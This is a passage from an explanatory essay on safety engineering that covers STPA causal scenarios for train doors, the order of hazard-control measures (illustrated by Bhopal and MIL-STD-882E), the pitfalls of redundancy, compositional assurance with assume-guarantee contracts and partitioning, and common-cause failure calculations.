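Thomas proposes that a computer check the tables for conflicts, meaning contexts in which both giving and withholding a command are hazardous. This check would not flag an emergency on a moving train, because he marked withholding the command as not hazardous there. He still calls the situation a conflict, and asks whether it is safer to trap the passengers or let them risk a fall. The check is useful, but it depends on the judgements people have already entered.

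Thomas raises a similar question about a person caught in a door after the train has left the platform and stopped. Opening the door could free them, but they might fall out. He assumes that the door should stay shut and that the system should alert a member of the crew. This assumption again leads to a requirement outside the door controller.

### Step 4: causal scenarios

In the last step, analysts look for two kinds of explanation for how a hazard could arise in practice. The controller might give an unsafe command or withhold a necessary one because it has failed, follows a bad rule, acts on another controller's unsafe command or has a wrong process model. Or the controller might act correctly but something else goes wrong, such as a motor not responding.

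In one scenario for the doors, a train stops in a tunnel, short of the station, with no emergency. The platform sensor has failed and still signals that the train is aligned, as it was at the previous station. The controller opens the doors, as its rule requires, and a passenger steps out into the tunnel. This is H-2, and it leads to requirements for two components. The sensor must signal "not aligned" when it fails, and the controller must treat the train as not aligned if it receives no signal or a corrupted one.

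These requirements can also put people at risk. A controller that wrongly registers the train as away from a platform might not reopen a door that is closing on someone, because it is supposed to keep the doors shut there. Thomas lists this among the process model errors that can lead to a hazard. Besides choosing a "safe" signal for the sensor, the designers therefore have to consider how the controller will protect a person in the doorway when the sensor is wrong.

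In another scenario, no component fails. Suppose the controller uses wheel rotation to tell whether the train is moving. The train brakes on slippery rails as it enters a station, the wheels lock, and it slides along the platform. The sensor correctly indicates that the wheels are not turning, so the controller registers the train as stopped and aligned, and opens the doors while the train is still moving. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem on aircraft, where locked wheels can give a speed reading of zero during a landing.

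The designers need to require the controller to confirm that the train itself has stopped, using information that does not depend on wheel rotation. A more reliable wheel sensor would not help, because this one measured the wheels correctly.

People may also be unable to get out even when the controller has correct information and promptly gives the open command, because a fire may already have disabled the door motor. Thomas derives a requirement to design and place the motor so that it can survive such conditions. His other examples include an emergency sensor that works correctly but cannot detect the kind of emergency that occurs, such as smoke. One of his remedies is a manual emergency lever.

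According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list causes without connecting them. "Speed sensor failure" and "loss of power" are not scenarios, because they leave out what the controller would then do and why that would be dangerous. An analyst who considers such causes one at a time is more or less doing an FMEA.

### The record from loss to requirement

Each entry in an STPA analysis refers to the one it came from. For the failed platform sensor, the record might look like this:

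| Entry | Content | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Someone is injured by falling out of the train | Stakeholders |
| Hazard H-2 | The doors are open while the train is moving, or while it is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency | L-1 |
| Unsafe control action U-1 | The door controller gives the open command while the train is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency | H-2 |
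| Controller constraint C-1 | The door controller must not give the open command in that context | U-1 |
| Scenario S-1 | The platform sensor fails and signals alignment in a tunnel | U-1 |
| Component requirement R-1 | The platform sensor must signal "not aligned" when it fails | S-1 |

An engineer asked to make the sensor cheaper can trace R-1 back through these entries to a passenger stepping out into a tunnel. Someone starting from H-2 can follow the entries in the other direction to find every requirement meant to prevent that hazard.

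Leveson and Thomas say that every planned change needs a hazard analysis, but the record can limit how much of the old analysis engineers have to redo. If the railway buys a different make of platform sensor that sends the same signal, the hazards and the table of contexts still apply, but the engineers need to reconsider the scenarios that involve the sensor, starting with what it signals when it fails.

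If the railway lets passengers open the doors with a button, it adds a new source of commands, so the engineers have to revise the control structure, find the contexts in which those commands are dangerous and work out new scenarios. The planned semi-automatic operation of the Tokaido Shinkansen is a larger change of this kind. According to Suzuki, it could reduce the driver's workload but also creates new risks by making the interactions between the automation, people and infrastructure more complex.

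A change in how the railway uses the train can affect even earlier steps of the analysis. Suppose the railway starts running long trains to stations with short platforms. Some doors will then be at the platform while others are not, so "aligned" can no longer describe the train as a whole. Although the doors themselves haven't changed, the engineers have to restate H-2 for each door and redo the table, and the controller needs a way to open only some of the doors.

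The record contains only the connections that somebody has already identified. Even a perfect record of the older 737, which did not have MCAS, could not have included the effect of a false sensor reading on MCAS. Engineers adding a new function therefore have to analyse its commands, starting from the system hazards, as well as look up the entries for the parts it uses.

Some changes happen without anyone planning them or regarding them as design changes. For these, Leveson recommends regularly checking the assumptions behind the analysis. At Moerdijk, one assumption was that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. A check for changes in the catalyst's composition could have prompted someone to repeat the tests before the plant restarted.

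## Eliminating, preventing and limiting hazards

STPA turns a hazard into requirements, but the same hazard can lead to very different requirements. A chemical plant could protect its neighbours from a toxic gas with a better valve, a siren, or a process that does not use the gas at all. Safety engineers have a standard order in which to consider such measures. Leveson gives it in *Software System Safety* (2004), a set of lecture slides:

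1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Prevent it, or make it occur less often.
3. Control it if it occurs.
4. Limit the damage.

Engineers should start at the top, but they can combine measures from several levels.

### A toxic release at each level

Suppose a pesticide plant stores 40 tonnes of a toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The hazard is that the liquid or its vapour escapes from the tank and pipes. Something similar happened in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, in what Leveson calls the worst industrial accident in history. By her account, a worker washed out some pipes without inserting a slip blind, a plate that blocks a pipe. Water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a relief valve later opened, and the wind carried the chemical into a populated area.

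The company could eliminate the hazard by making the pesticide without the chemical, provided the new process has no comparable hazard. Engineers in the industry call this inherently safer design, which also includes using less of a dangerous substance. If the plant made the chemical only as fast as it used it, there would be no tank and the pipes might hold 20 kilograms. Leveson lists smaller quantities under elimination, but this change removes the danger to the town only if 20 kilograms cannot hurt anyone there and nobody later installs a tank to keep production going during interruptions.

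To prevent a release, designers could add an interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. This one would keep the washing water shut off until a slip blind was in place in the pipe. It would not help if water reached the tank another way, such as through a leaking cooling coil. It also depends on the sensor detecting the blind correctly and on maintenance crews not bypassing the interlock when they are in a hurry.

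If the pressure rises anyway, a relief valve can open before the tank bursts, and a shutdown system can stop the pumps. The valve protects people only if the vapour goes somewhere harmless. At Bhopal, as at Kletz's batch reactor, the vapour went into the atmosphere. The plant therefore needs a scrubber to remove the toxic vapour chemically, and it must be switched on and large enough for the worst flow. The shutdown system helps only if stopping is safe. At Moerdijk, an automatic system closed an outlet, which also trapped gas in the reactor.

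A wall around the tank would contain spilled liquid but not vapour, so the last resort is to evacuate the town. This works only if residents hear the siren, know what it means and leave before the vapour arrives, and the plant's designers control almost none of this.

Such assumptions can stop being true while the equipment remains in place. According to Leveson, cost cutting and political pressure in the years before the Bhopal accident led the owners to eliminate refrigeration, postpone maintenance and reduce the workforce. She thinks something else would have set off an accident even if the worker had inserted the slip blind. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar leak had occurred the year before with much less serious consequences.

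### The military order

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, is the current edition of the standard that grew out of the missile programmes. The department amended it in September 2023. In October 2024, two department officials reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but the department had not yet decided whether to keep and revise it (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024).

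The 2012 text lists five kinds of measure "in order of decreasing effectiveness": eliminating the hazard through design selection, altering the design to reduce risk, adding engineered features or devices, providing warning devices, and relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The first of four headings in an earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, was "design for minimum risk". The current edition separates elimination from other design changes.

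| Measure at the plant | Leveson's order | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
| Process that does not use the chemical | Eliminate | Eliminate through design selection |
| 20 kilograms instead of 40 tonnes | Eliminate | Alter the design |
| Interlock on the washing water | Prevent | Engineered feature or device |
| Rule that crews must insert a slip blind | Prevent | Procedures and training |
| Relief valve, scrubber and shutdown system | Control | Engineered feature or device |
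| Siren | Limit damage | Warning device |
| Evacuation drills | Limit damage | Procedures and training |

Leveson sorts measures mainly by when they act, and the military standard sorts them by type, so the two can rank the same measures differently. Leveson puts the slip-blind rule above the scrubber because the rule acts before anything has escaped. The military standard puts the scrubber first because a scrubber does not rely on someone remembering a rule. At Bhopal the worker did not insert the blind, which favours the military order. But a scrubber also needs people to maintain it, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

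The two orders also use words differently. In the military standard, a "mitigation measure" is any action that eliminates a hazard, makes an accident less likely or makes it less severe. Replacing the chemical therefore counts as mitigation, although many people use "mitigate" to mean limiting the harm once something has gone wrong. "Prevent" in Leveson's order means preventing the hazard, which here is the escape of the chemical. The standard's hazards, like the Air Force's, include a tank full of toxic liquid that isn't leaking. An engineer using Leveson's terms could say that the interlock prevents the hazard, while one using the standard's terms would say that the hazard remains and the interlock reduces its risk.

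### Why elimination comes first

Elimination works even against causes that nobody has predicted. Suppose known causes would release the chemical once in 100 years, and unknown causes would release it once in 1,000 years, although nobody could calculate the second figure in practice. Perfect interlocks against every known cause would still leave one release in 1,000 years. Removing the chemical would prevent both kinds of release.

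Under MIL-STD-882E, a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least a medium risk even when an accident is "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million. Only eliminating the hazard removes the risk rating, and under the standard no amount of training, warnings or protective equipment counts as elimination.

Unknown causes explain only part of the order, because an evacuation, like a ship's lifeboats, can also work whatever the cause. Evacuation comes last because by the time it is needed, the chemical has escaped, there is little time, and success depends on many people outside the plant. But an evacuation plan is still worth having even if the interlocks seem excellent, because there may be unknown causes.

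Protective equipment can also cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where designers had added a piece of zirconium as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Redundancy, the use of spare components or duplicate systems, can have the same problem. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) describes NASA's experience with an experimental aircraft, part of a programme that, according to the abstract, investigated new technologies on the F-16 fighter. Leveson, citing Mackall, writes that the aircraft had two versions of its computer control system, along with software to manage the redundancy. She writes that every software problem found in flight testing came from errors in the redundancy management, while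 the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Managing two computers can create a problem that neither has alone. Suppose an aircraft changes to a different control mode at 200 knots. Two healthy computers read the airspeed a fraction of a second apart, and one gets 199.9 knots and the other 200.1. They now give different commands, and the software managing them has to determine whether one has failed. If it wrongly concludes that one has, it shuts down a working computer.

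In the NASA flight tests, all the software errors came from the redundancy management, which the designers had added to protect against such errors. The case covers only one aircraft and the problems found in those tests. It does not show that the aircraft would have been safer with one computer, because a spare helps when a computer breaks down, unless the same cause disables both.

Extra protection can also encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues write that managers approved the cold-weather launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 partly because they relied on a second O-ring (a rubber seal) to hold if the first failed. Instead, the first O-ring's failure led the second to fail too.

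The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from accidents like the one at the Fermi reactor that, in systems with many tightly linked parts, safety measures add complexity and so make accidents more likely. Dulac and colleagues reply that redundancy was the only engineering solution he considered, and that many other measures make a system simpler. For example, connectors that fit only one way would have prevented the reversed electrical plugs of the early missile programmes without an alarm or an extra inspector.

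They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive approaches, and interlocks among the most effective. But Leveson's slides put redundancy and interlocks on the same level, above protection systems. Engineers should therefore use the order to decide what to consider first, but still compare the actual measures.

### Why timing matters

In her 2003 white paper, Leveson says that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made while engineers are developing the concept and defining the requirements. She cites William Johnson's book *MORT Safety Assurance Systems* (1980), but gives no data and does not explain how the decisions were counted. Choosing a chemical process and choosing the wording of a warning label might each count as one decision. Even an accurate percentage would not measure how much of the risk those early decisions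 determine.

Hazard analysis is best started early, when the design is easier to change. At the pesticide plant, the choice of process determines which chemicals the company must store, and therefore the tanks, pipes, scrubber, operator training and perhaps the site. Before construction, engineers can change the process by redoing calculations and drawings, but afterwards the company may have to replace much of the plant. Leveson says that chemical companies often analyse hazards late in design or once the plant exists, when adding protective devices may be the only option that avoids costly changes.

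Under the military standard, engineers should eliminate hazards if possible, and otherwise reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. A team that finds the hazard late can therefore follow this order correctly and still end up with only a siren, because every better measure has become too expensive.

The 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter cost an average of about $1.7 million each. This suggests that late changes are expensive, but nobody has shown what the same changes would have cost during design. Some late changes are cheap. For example, making the batch reactor's computer open the water valve first would probably have taken little work even after the plant had opened.

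### When elimination moves the hazard

A company can eliminate a hazard in one place and create another elsewhere. Suppose the pesticide plant buys its chemical, uses 400 tonnes a year, and replaces its 40-tonne tank with a 2-tonne one. Lorries that used to bring 20 tonnes at a time now bring 2, so the plant gets 200 deliveries a year instead of 20. If one delivery in 10,000 ends in a leak, the plant can expect a delivery leak every 50 years instead of every 500.

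Each leak would be smaller, so if every leak emptied the lorry, deliveries would release an average of 40 kilograms a year under either arrangement. The small tank might still be much safer, because 40 tonnes can no longer escape at once. But if 2 tonnes is enough to kill people along the road, the change would make fatal delivery accidents ten times as frequent.

A less toxic substitute can cause similar trouble if it catches fire easily. The foreword to MIL-STD-882E warns that measures "optimized for only one discipline may create hazards in other disciplines", and calls for specialists such as fire protection engineers and environmental engineers to coordinate their work. The company could also buy a finished ingredient from a supplier that stores the toxic chemical at its own factory. That would eliminate the hazard within the plant's boundary, but might increase the risk to the supplier's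 neighbours.

This is a serious objection to assuming that elimination is always best, but a less serious one to the order itself, provided engineers compare the whole system's hazards before and after the change.

### When elimination costs the system its purpose

Closing a plant is the surest way to prevent toxic releases, and keeping the lights at a crossing always red would prevent every collision there. Dulac and colleagues note that always putting safety first would mean never launching a spacecraft, flying an aircraft or generating electricity. They add that aircraft carriers could reduce accidents by slowing down landings and allowing only the most experienced pilots to land, and only in perfect weather. The navy's pilots would then have too little training for combat.

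In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines transformed industry and transport, but their boilers often exploded. Leveson reports that attempts to add safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler. Accident rates fell rapidly only after the middle of the century, once engineers had learned how steam builds up. Returning to low-pressure steam would have eliminated the hazard much sooner, but it would also have given up the engines' main advantage.

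The order therefore cannot determine how much safety is worth. Dulac and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who called such questions "trans-scientific" because they involve moral and political choices as well as technical facts. The military standard requires engineers to record the possible measures, estimate how much each would reduce the risk, and get an authorised official to accept the remaining risk before exposing anyone to it. For the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the people who will use the system or be exposed to it must also agree.

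### Comparing designs

A top-down analysis helps with both objections because it compares every design against the same hazards and the same purpose. For the pesticide plant, the comparison might look like this:

| Design | Toxic release from storage | Toxic release during delivery | Fire | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tank with protective equipment | Up to 40 tonnes | 20 deliveries a year | Low risk | Continues if a delivery is late |
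| Small tank with the same equipment | Up to 2 tonnes | 200 deliveries a year | Low risk | Stops if a delivery is very late |
| Flammable substitute | None | None | New hazard | Costs more |

The tank's designer could fill in only the storage column, and so would prefer the small tank. To notice the extra deliveries and the fire hazard, someone has to include the lorries in the system and ask what else could hurt people. The table does not show which design is best, and it would omit any hazard that nobody had listed.

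If the company chooses the substitute, engineers can use the record linking hazards to requirements to remove whatever was needed only because of the toxic chemical, including the scrubber, the slip-blind interlock and the siren. This makes the plant simpler, although the fire hazard needs new requirements.

Engineers can also write a trade-off into a safety constraint. One of Leveson's constraints for air traffic control prohibits controllers from directing an aircraft into restricted airspace "unless avoiding a greater hazard". An engineer who considered only restricted airspace would have no reason to include the exception.

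## When components can be assessed separately

A company that makes brakes for eight car manufacturers would rather show once that they are safe than do so eight times. The manufacturers would benefit too, because each could compare several suppliers' brakes without repeating the whole analysis. Rushby (2001) makes this case for aircraft software in *Modular Certification*. He adds that engineers already build aircraft from separate components with interfaces between them, and informally reuse arguments from one aircraft to the next. In other fields, a new analysis of every complete system may be impractical. Procter (2016) describes a plan for hospitals to assemble medical systems at the point of care from components they already trust, in *A Development and Assurance Process for Medical Application Platform Apps*. A nurse who needs to connect one company's pump to another company's monitor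 cannot wait months for an analysis of that pair.

Assessing components separately is worthwhile only if combining the separate arguments takes less work than analysing the whole system and is just as safe. Rushby considers this infeasible in its most general form. Engineers specify interfaces for normal operation, but many hazards come from abnormal operation, which can bypass those interfaces. For example, Concorde's tyres had a mechanical interface with the runway and a thermal one with the bay they folded into while hot. Neither interface would lead anyone to consider what a piece of burst tyre could do to a fuel tank.

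He therefore narrows the question to programs that share computers on an aircraft, where designers can control most of the ways one program affects another. Separate assessment may work there if each program's specification includes what it needs from the others, if nothing else can pass between them, and if one failure cannot set off a series of others.

### Contracts

An assume-guarantee contract specifies a component in the form "if the surroundings do A, this component does G". Suppose component 1 guarantees p if its surroundings provide q, and component 2 guarantees q if its surroundings provide p. When engineers connect the two, each becomes the other's surroundings. The basic rule for combining contracts is that the pair then guarantees both p and q, under certain technical conditions.

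Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a small numerical example for a software tool that checks such contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Input below 20 | Output below twice its input |
| B | Input below 20 | Output below its input plus 15 |
| C | Nothing | Output equals the sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | Input below 10 | Output below 50 |

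Suppose the system's input goes to both A and B, and C adds their outputs. An input below 10 satisfies both assumptions. A's output is then below 20 and B's is below 25, so the total is below 45 and the system meets its guarantee.

If B takes its input from A instead, B's assumption still holds, but its output can be anything below 35 and the total anything below 55. With an input of 9.9, for example, A could produce 19.7 and B 34.6, which add up to 54.3. But if all the values are whole numbers, the input is at most 9, A's output at most 17 and B's at most 31, so the total is at most 48 and the guarantee holds. To work this out, an engineer needs to know how A, B and C are connected and what kind of numbers they exchange, but doesn't need to know what is inside them.

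### Circular assumptions

In the basic rule, each component relies on the other, and Rushby warns that such reasoning is "circular and potentially unsound". For example, two computers might control the heaters at either end of a tank, each sending its temperature setting to the other and adopting whatever setting it receives. Each computer meets the contract "if the other computer always sends a safe setting, this one does too", but the two contracts together don't guarantee that the settings are safe. If both computers start at a dangerous 200 degrees, they will send 200 back and forth forever without breaking either contract, because each contract requires nothing once its assumption is false.

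The reasoning becomes valid if both computers start at a safe setting and each setting depends only on what the other computer sent one step earlier. Both settings are then safe at step 0. If both are safe at step n, each computer receives a safe setting, so both are safe at step n + 1. Neither setting can therefore become dangerous at any step.

This argument works for requirements that something bad must never happen, but not for requirements that something good must eventually happen. For example, if two programs' contracts require each to release a record after the other has released one, the programs can deadlock and wait forever without breaking their contracts.

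### Two lights and a clock

At the crossing with two traffic lights, fixed time slots allow a separate rule for each light. For example, in a repeating 60-second cycle, the main road may be green only from second 0 to second 25, and the side road only from second 30 to second 55. An inspector with an accurate clock can then check each light alone, because the rules already divide the time between the two roads.

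If the side road's specification said 20 to 45 instead, a light that followed it would pass the same inspection, but cars could collide during five seconds of every cycle.

How closely the lights' clocks must agree depends on the gap between the greens. Suppose a cyclist who enters at the last moment of green needs 3 seconds to get across. The 5-second gap then leaves 2 seconds for disagreement between the clocks. If each clock can gain or lose 1 second a day, the difference between them can grow by 2 seconds a day:

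| Time since someone set the clocks | Largest difference | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 seconds | The cyclist just gets across |
| 2 days | 4 seconds | The other road turns green with the cyclist still in the crossing |
| 7 days | 14 seconds | Both roads are green for 9 seconds in every cycle |

The contract for each light must therefore assume that the clocks agree to within 2 seconds, and another component, such as a radio time signal, has to make that true.

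Engineers can also check assumptions while a system is running. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) recommends splitting an assumption that is hard to monitor into smaller ones that are easier to monitor. Neither traffic light can read the other's clock, but each can compare its own clock with the radio signal. If both clocks are within 1 second of the signal, they are within 2 seconds of each other. A light that finds a larger error in its own clock can switch both roads to flashing amber. The smaller assumptions must together imply the original one. Checking only that both clocks show the same date would not be enough, because they could still be an hour apart.

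### Finding the assumptions

Two companies that design components without knowing about each other are unlikely to write contracts that match. Rushby says a match would take good luck or "unusual prescience". He suggests designing a component first and then working out the weakest assumptions under which it does its job. Anyone who later connects it to something else needs to check only those assumptions.

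He tries this on a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. A distributor sends the same input to two identical processors, and a checker compares their results. If the results agree, the checker passes one on, and otherwise it signals a fault. Rushby used a computer to search for cases in which the pair delivers a wrong result without signalling a fault. Whenever the search found one, he added an assumption that excluded it and searched again. With the checker itself assumed to be perfect, the pair needed four assumptions:

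- Two faulty processors never produce the same wrong result.
- The distributor never sends two different inputs from which healthy processors calculate the same wrong result.
- The distributor never sends a wrong input to a healthy processor whose result then matches that of a faulty one.
- The distributor never sends the same wrong input to both processors.

The assumption about healthy processors is easy to overlook. Suppose the processors square their input and the correct input is 2. If the distributor sends 3 to one and −3 to the other, both calculate 9 and the checker detects no error. Rushby notes that analysts often simplify such a model by having the processors add 1. That would hide the problem, because different inputs would then always give different results. Designers can avoid this assumption by having each processor send its input to the checker along with its result.

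Two of the other cases require two faults at once, which Rushby considers improbable. In the remaining case, both processors receive the same wrong input, and whoever uses the pair must prevent this. In his account, discovering an assumption also means discovering a hazard, because each assumption is the negation of something that could go wrong. Even here, the search needed a definition of the right result, which Rushby supplied by adding an ideal processor to the model.

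### Partitioning

Contracts cover only the interactions that their authors know about. On older airliners, each function had its own computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system but could not stop that system from calculating. Newer aircraft save money by running many functions on shared equipment. On that equipment, a faulty program could overwrite another's memory, use all the processor's time or flood the network with messages.

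Partitioning blocks these unintended interactions, so that each program runs as if it had its own computer. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, describes the aim as restoring the fault containment that separate computers used to provide. A small, carefully checked layer of software keeps the programs apart on each processor. On the network, extra devices limit when or how often each computer can transmit. The protection has to come from outside the programs, because a faulty program may interfere with the others.

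Partitioning lets engineers add a component without losing the properties they have already established for the others. This addresses Rushby's example, in which component C could break down and flood the data line that components A and B used. But engineers must still design the partitions themselves at the system level. Rushby writes that the configuration for one aircraft, which specifies where each program runs and what it may communicate with, takes up many megabytes.

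Partitioning cannot prevent a program from sending wrong data through a permitted connection. It also cannot prevent components from affecting each other physically. For example, separating the software for an aircraft's wheels from the software for its fuel system would not stop a burst tyre from hitting the fuel tank.

### Contracts for failures

A thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller. For normal operation, its contract can assume that the data are correct and recent. But a safety assessment must also consider what the reverser does when the controller has failed, so Rushby adds abnormal assumptions and guarantees to each contract. The reverser's contract might assume only that the data could be missing or out of date, and guarantee that the reverser will detect this and respond safely.

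This could lead to what Rushby calls a "domino effect". Suppose a broken sensor forces the engine controller to weaken its guarantee, and the reverser then weakens its own. If that forced the engine controller to weaken its guarantee again, one broken sensor could gradually disable both. To prevent this, he numbers the guarantees upwards from 0, which is normal operation, and grades internal faults in the same way. If a component's own faults are no worse than level i, and everything it interacts with delivers guarantees at level i or better, it must also deliver a guarantee at level i or better.

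Some precautions against lost messages make such chains more likely. If the engine controller waits for the reverser to acknowledge each message, a failed reverser can stop the engine controller too. Rushby advises designers not to let one component control another's progress. The engine controller should send its data and carry on, and the reverser should cope if nothing arrives.

Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani (2006), in *Safety-Oriented Design of Component Assemblies using Safety Interfaces*, applied a similar approach to an adaptive cruise control system for cars, which had four components and 18 fault modes in total. They derived an interface for each component that described its behaviour under faults, then used the interfaces to check the effects of each fault alone and of selected pairs of faults. This shows that engineers can include failures in a component-based analysis of a small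 system. But Elmqvist and Nadjm-Tehrani checked the faults against a safety property of the whole assembly, which someone had to choose first.

### The property nobody stated

Engineers might verify that a system has properties P, Q and R, and then see it fail because it lacks a property S that nobody thought to state, which Rushby calls an unanticipated requirement. S can be hard to think of because it may involve concepts that do not apply to the components. For example, a brake only has to press on a disc when it receives a command, so the concept of collision does not apply to it. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) claims only that contracts can assure a subset of safety properties and help to control emergent behaviour, not that they eliminate it.

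Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, tried to find out how far engineers can divide a safety goal among subsystems. They gave mathematical definitions of "composable" and "emergent" behaviour. As Rushby summarises the approach, engineers look for local goals g₁, g₂ and so on that together are equivalent to the system's goal G. If the local goals are enough, the goal is composable:

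G = g₁ and g₂ and … and gₙ

If it is emergent, the equation needs an extra element X, which may be unknown:

G = g₁ and g₂ and … and gₙ and X

Engineers then try to make X as small as possible.

For example, suppose a car must not hit a stationary obstacle. Its sensor must detect the obstacle at 50 metres and report it within 0.5 seconds, its computer must command braking within another 0.2 seconds, and its brakes must apply full force within another 0.3 seconds. On a dry road, full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car travels 20 metres in the 1 second before full braking and another 25 while braking, so it stops with 5 metres to spare. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it needs about 64 metres and hits the obstacle, although every subsystem has met its goal.

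A speed limit of 21 metres per second would make X smaller, because the car could then stop in about 49 metres. But X would still include the road, because if ice halves the braking, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 70 metres to stop.

Black and Koopman used Indirect Control Path Analysis to derive safety goals for the key subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle. The technique identifies the components that affect a system safety goal and how they relate to it. They then monitored both the system goals and the subsystem goals while an implementation of the vehicle ran. The subsystem monitors detected some violations of the system goals but missed others, so the subsystem goals did not fully cover the system goals. Monitoring at both levels also revealed some safety-related errors that testers might not have noticed.

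Subsystem monitors are therefore useful, but they do not replace a monitor for the whole vehicle. Rushby makes the more basic criticism that the approach has an "impoverished view" of how local goals combine when components interact. A simple list of goals leaves out how one component's behaviour can depend on another's. In the braking example, a contract could require the speed controller to keep the car slow enough to stop within the sensor's guaranteed range. That would account for speed better than a fixed limit, but engineers would still have to anticipate ice.

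### Proving each step down

If somebody states the right property for the whole system, engineers can try to prove that the requirements for its parts are enough to ensure it. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of design and argument patterns, says that the combination of components should be a "refinement" of the safety specification, meaning that the more detailed design must not allow anything the specification prohibits.

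In *Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues show how this works for a secure room. Their method, SHARCS, was developed at the University of Southampton and combines ideas from STPA with Event-B, a mathematical language for describing a system in increasing detail.

The first model contains only the set of people in the room and the set of authorised people, and leaves out the door. It requires everyone in the room to be authorised. People may enter only if they are authorised, and a theorem prover confirms that this rule is enough to meet the requirement.

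The next model adds a door, and the rule becomes that people may enter only if the door is open. To show that this is at least as strict as the original rule, the researchers had to prove that everyone who could walk through an open door was authorised. The proof requires an assumption about tailgating, where someone follows an authorised person in.

At first they assumed that people would approach the door only when it was closed, and allowed it to open only if everyone beside it was authorised. When they ran through possible scenarios, they found that an unauthorised person standing outside could trap an authorised one inside. They then assumed instead that authorised people would stop anyone else from following them in. They consider this more realistic, but acknowledge that it relies more on how people behave.

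Further steps add a lock, an alarm, a card and a fingerprint reader. The reader must check whether a finger matches the print stored on the card, and its manufacturer can test this without knowing anything about the room. But if the security office issues a card to the wrong person, the reader, lock and door can all work correctly and still let an intruder in. The analysis includes this possibility because it started with the question of who may enter the room.

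The researchers had to state their assumptions to construct the proof, although it did not make the room secure against tailgating. So far they have evaluated the method only on this security example. They expect it to work equally well for safety and plan to test that.

### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a component separately from the car, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down assumptions about the car and develops the component to suit them. The car manufacturer later checks that those assumptions hold in the actual car.

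*Safety of Software-Intensive Systems from First Principles*, a Codethink white paper (Albertella and Sherwood, 2021), calls this approach "fundamentally inapplicable" to systems that include complex software. It points out that the standards mainly suit small microcontrollers, while a typical modern car may contain more than 100 million lines of code. In a system the size of Linux, perhaps more than 99 per cent of the code has nothing to do with safety functions. Yet changing a single line, or the compiler or hardware, can completely alter how the software behaves.

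Later in the paper, they take a more moderate position. They accept that people can do useful safety work on a component without a complete system, and that the assumed context can be partial or abstract. Any claim about the component's safety then depends on that assumed context. They doubt the value of a full safety process for the component alone, because the manufacturer still has to check the assumptions and look for new hazards in the actual car. They also worry that a manufacturer could skip this work if someone claims the component has already been analysed sufficiently.

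Supporters of separate development could reply that the standard's approach already depends on checking the assumptions, so skipping the check is misuse. That is a fair defence of the principle, but the mistake is easy to make. On Ariane 5, the project partners considered the guidance equipment qualified and did not test it on the new trajectory. Assumptions are also harder to check for complex components. Those for a small brake controller might fit on a few pages, while a program running on Linux may depend on almost anything else that uses the same processor.

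Aviation has been more cautious. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby writes that he knows of no stringent certification regime that endorses assessing components separately and combining the results. He lists American guidance on reusable software components and on shared aircraft computers, but calls these mechanisms weak.

### Dividing a numerical target

Engineers can also divide a numerical target for the whole system among its components, as commercial aviation has long done. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes the usual process, in which engineers identify the hazards, estimate their risks, set safety requirements and allocate these to components, along with the maximum rate at which each component may fail. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels. For a function that operates continuously, the strictest level allows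 between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours.

If any of several components can cause a hazard alone, engineers add their failure rates. Suppose a railway allows one dangerous door opening in 10 million hours, and ten components could each cause one. If each component fails dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours, the railway meets its target. Each supplier can check its component against its own limit, but someone first had to study the whole door system to identify the ten components.

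If a system fails only when two redundant channels both fail, engineers multiply the channels' failure probabilities instead. Two channels that each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing have a one in a million chance of both failing only if the failures are independent, which they were not for the two units on Ariane 5.

Now suppose 10 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a flood or a shared power supply. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If p is the probability that one channel fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, the probability that both fail is approximately

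βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 1/1,000 and β = 10 per cent, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The pair is a hundred times less reliable than the calculation for independent channels suggests, and almost all of its failures come from shared causes. The second column of results shows what happens if engineers make each channel ten times as reliable without changing the share of common causes:

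| Share of failures with a common cause | Each channel fails once in 1,000 | Each channel fails once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 990,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Making each channel ten times as reliable makes the pair a hundred times as reliable if their failures are independent, but only ten times as reliable if 10 per cent of failures have common causes. A third channel would hardly help if those causes disabled it too.

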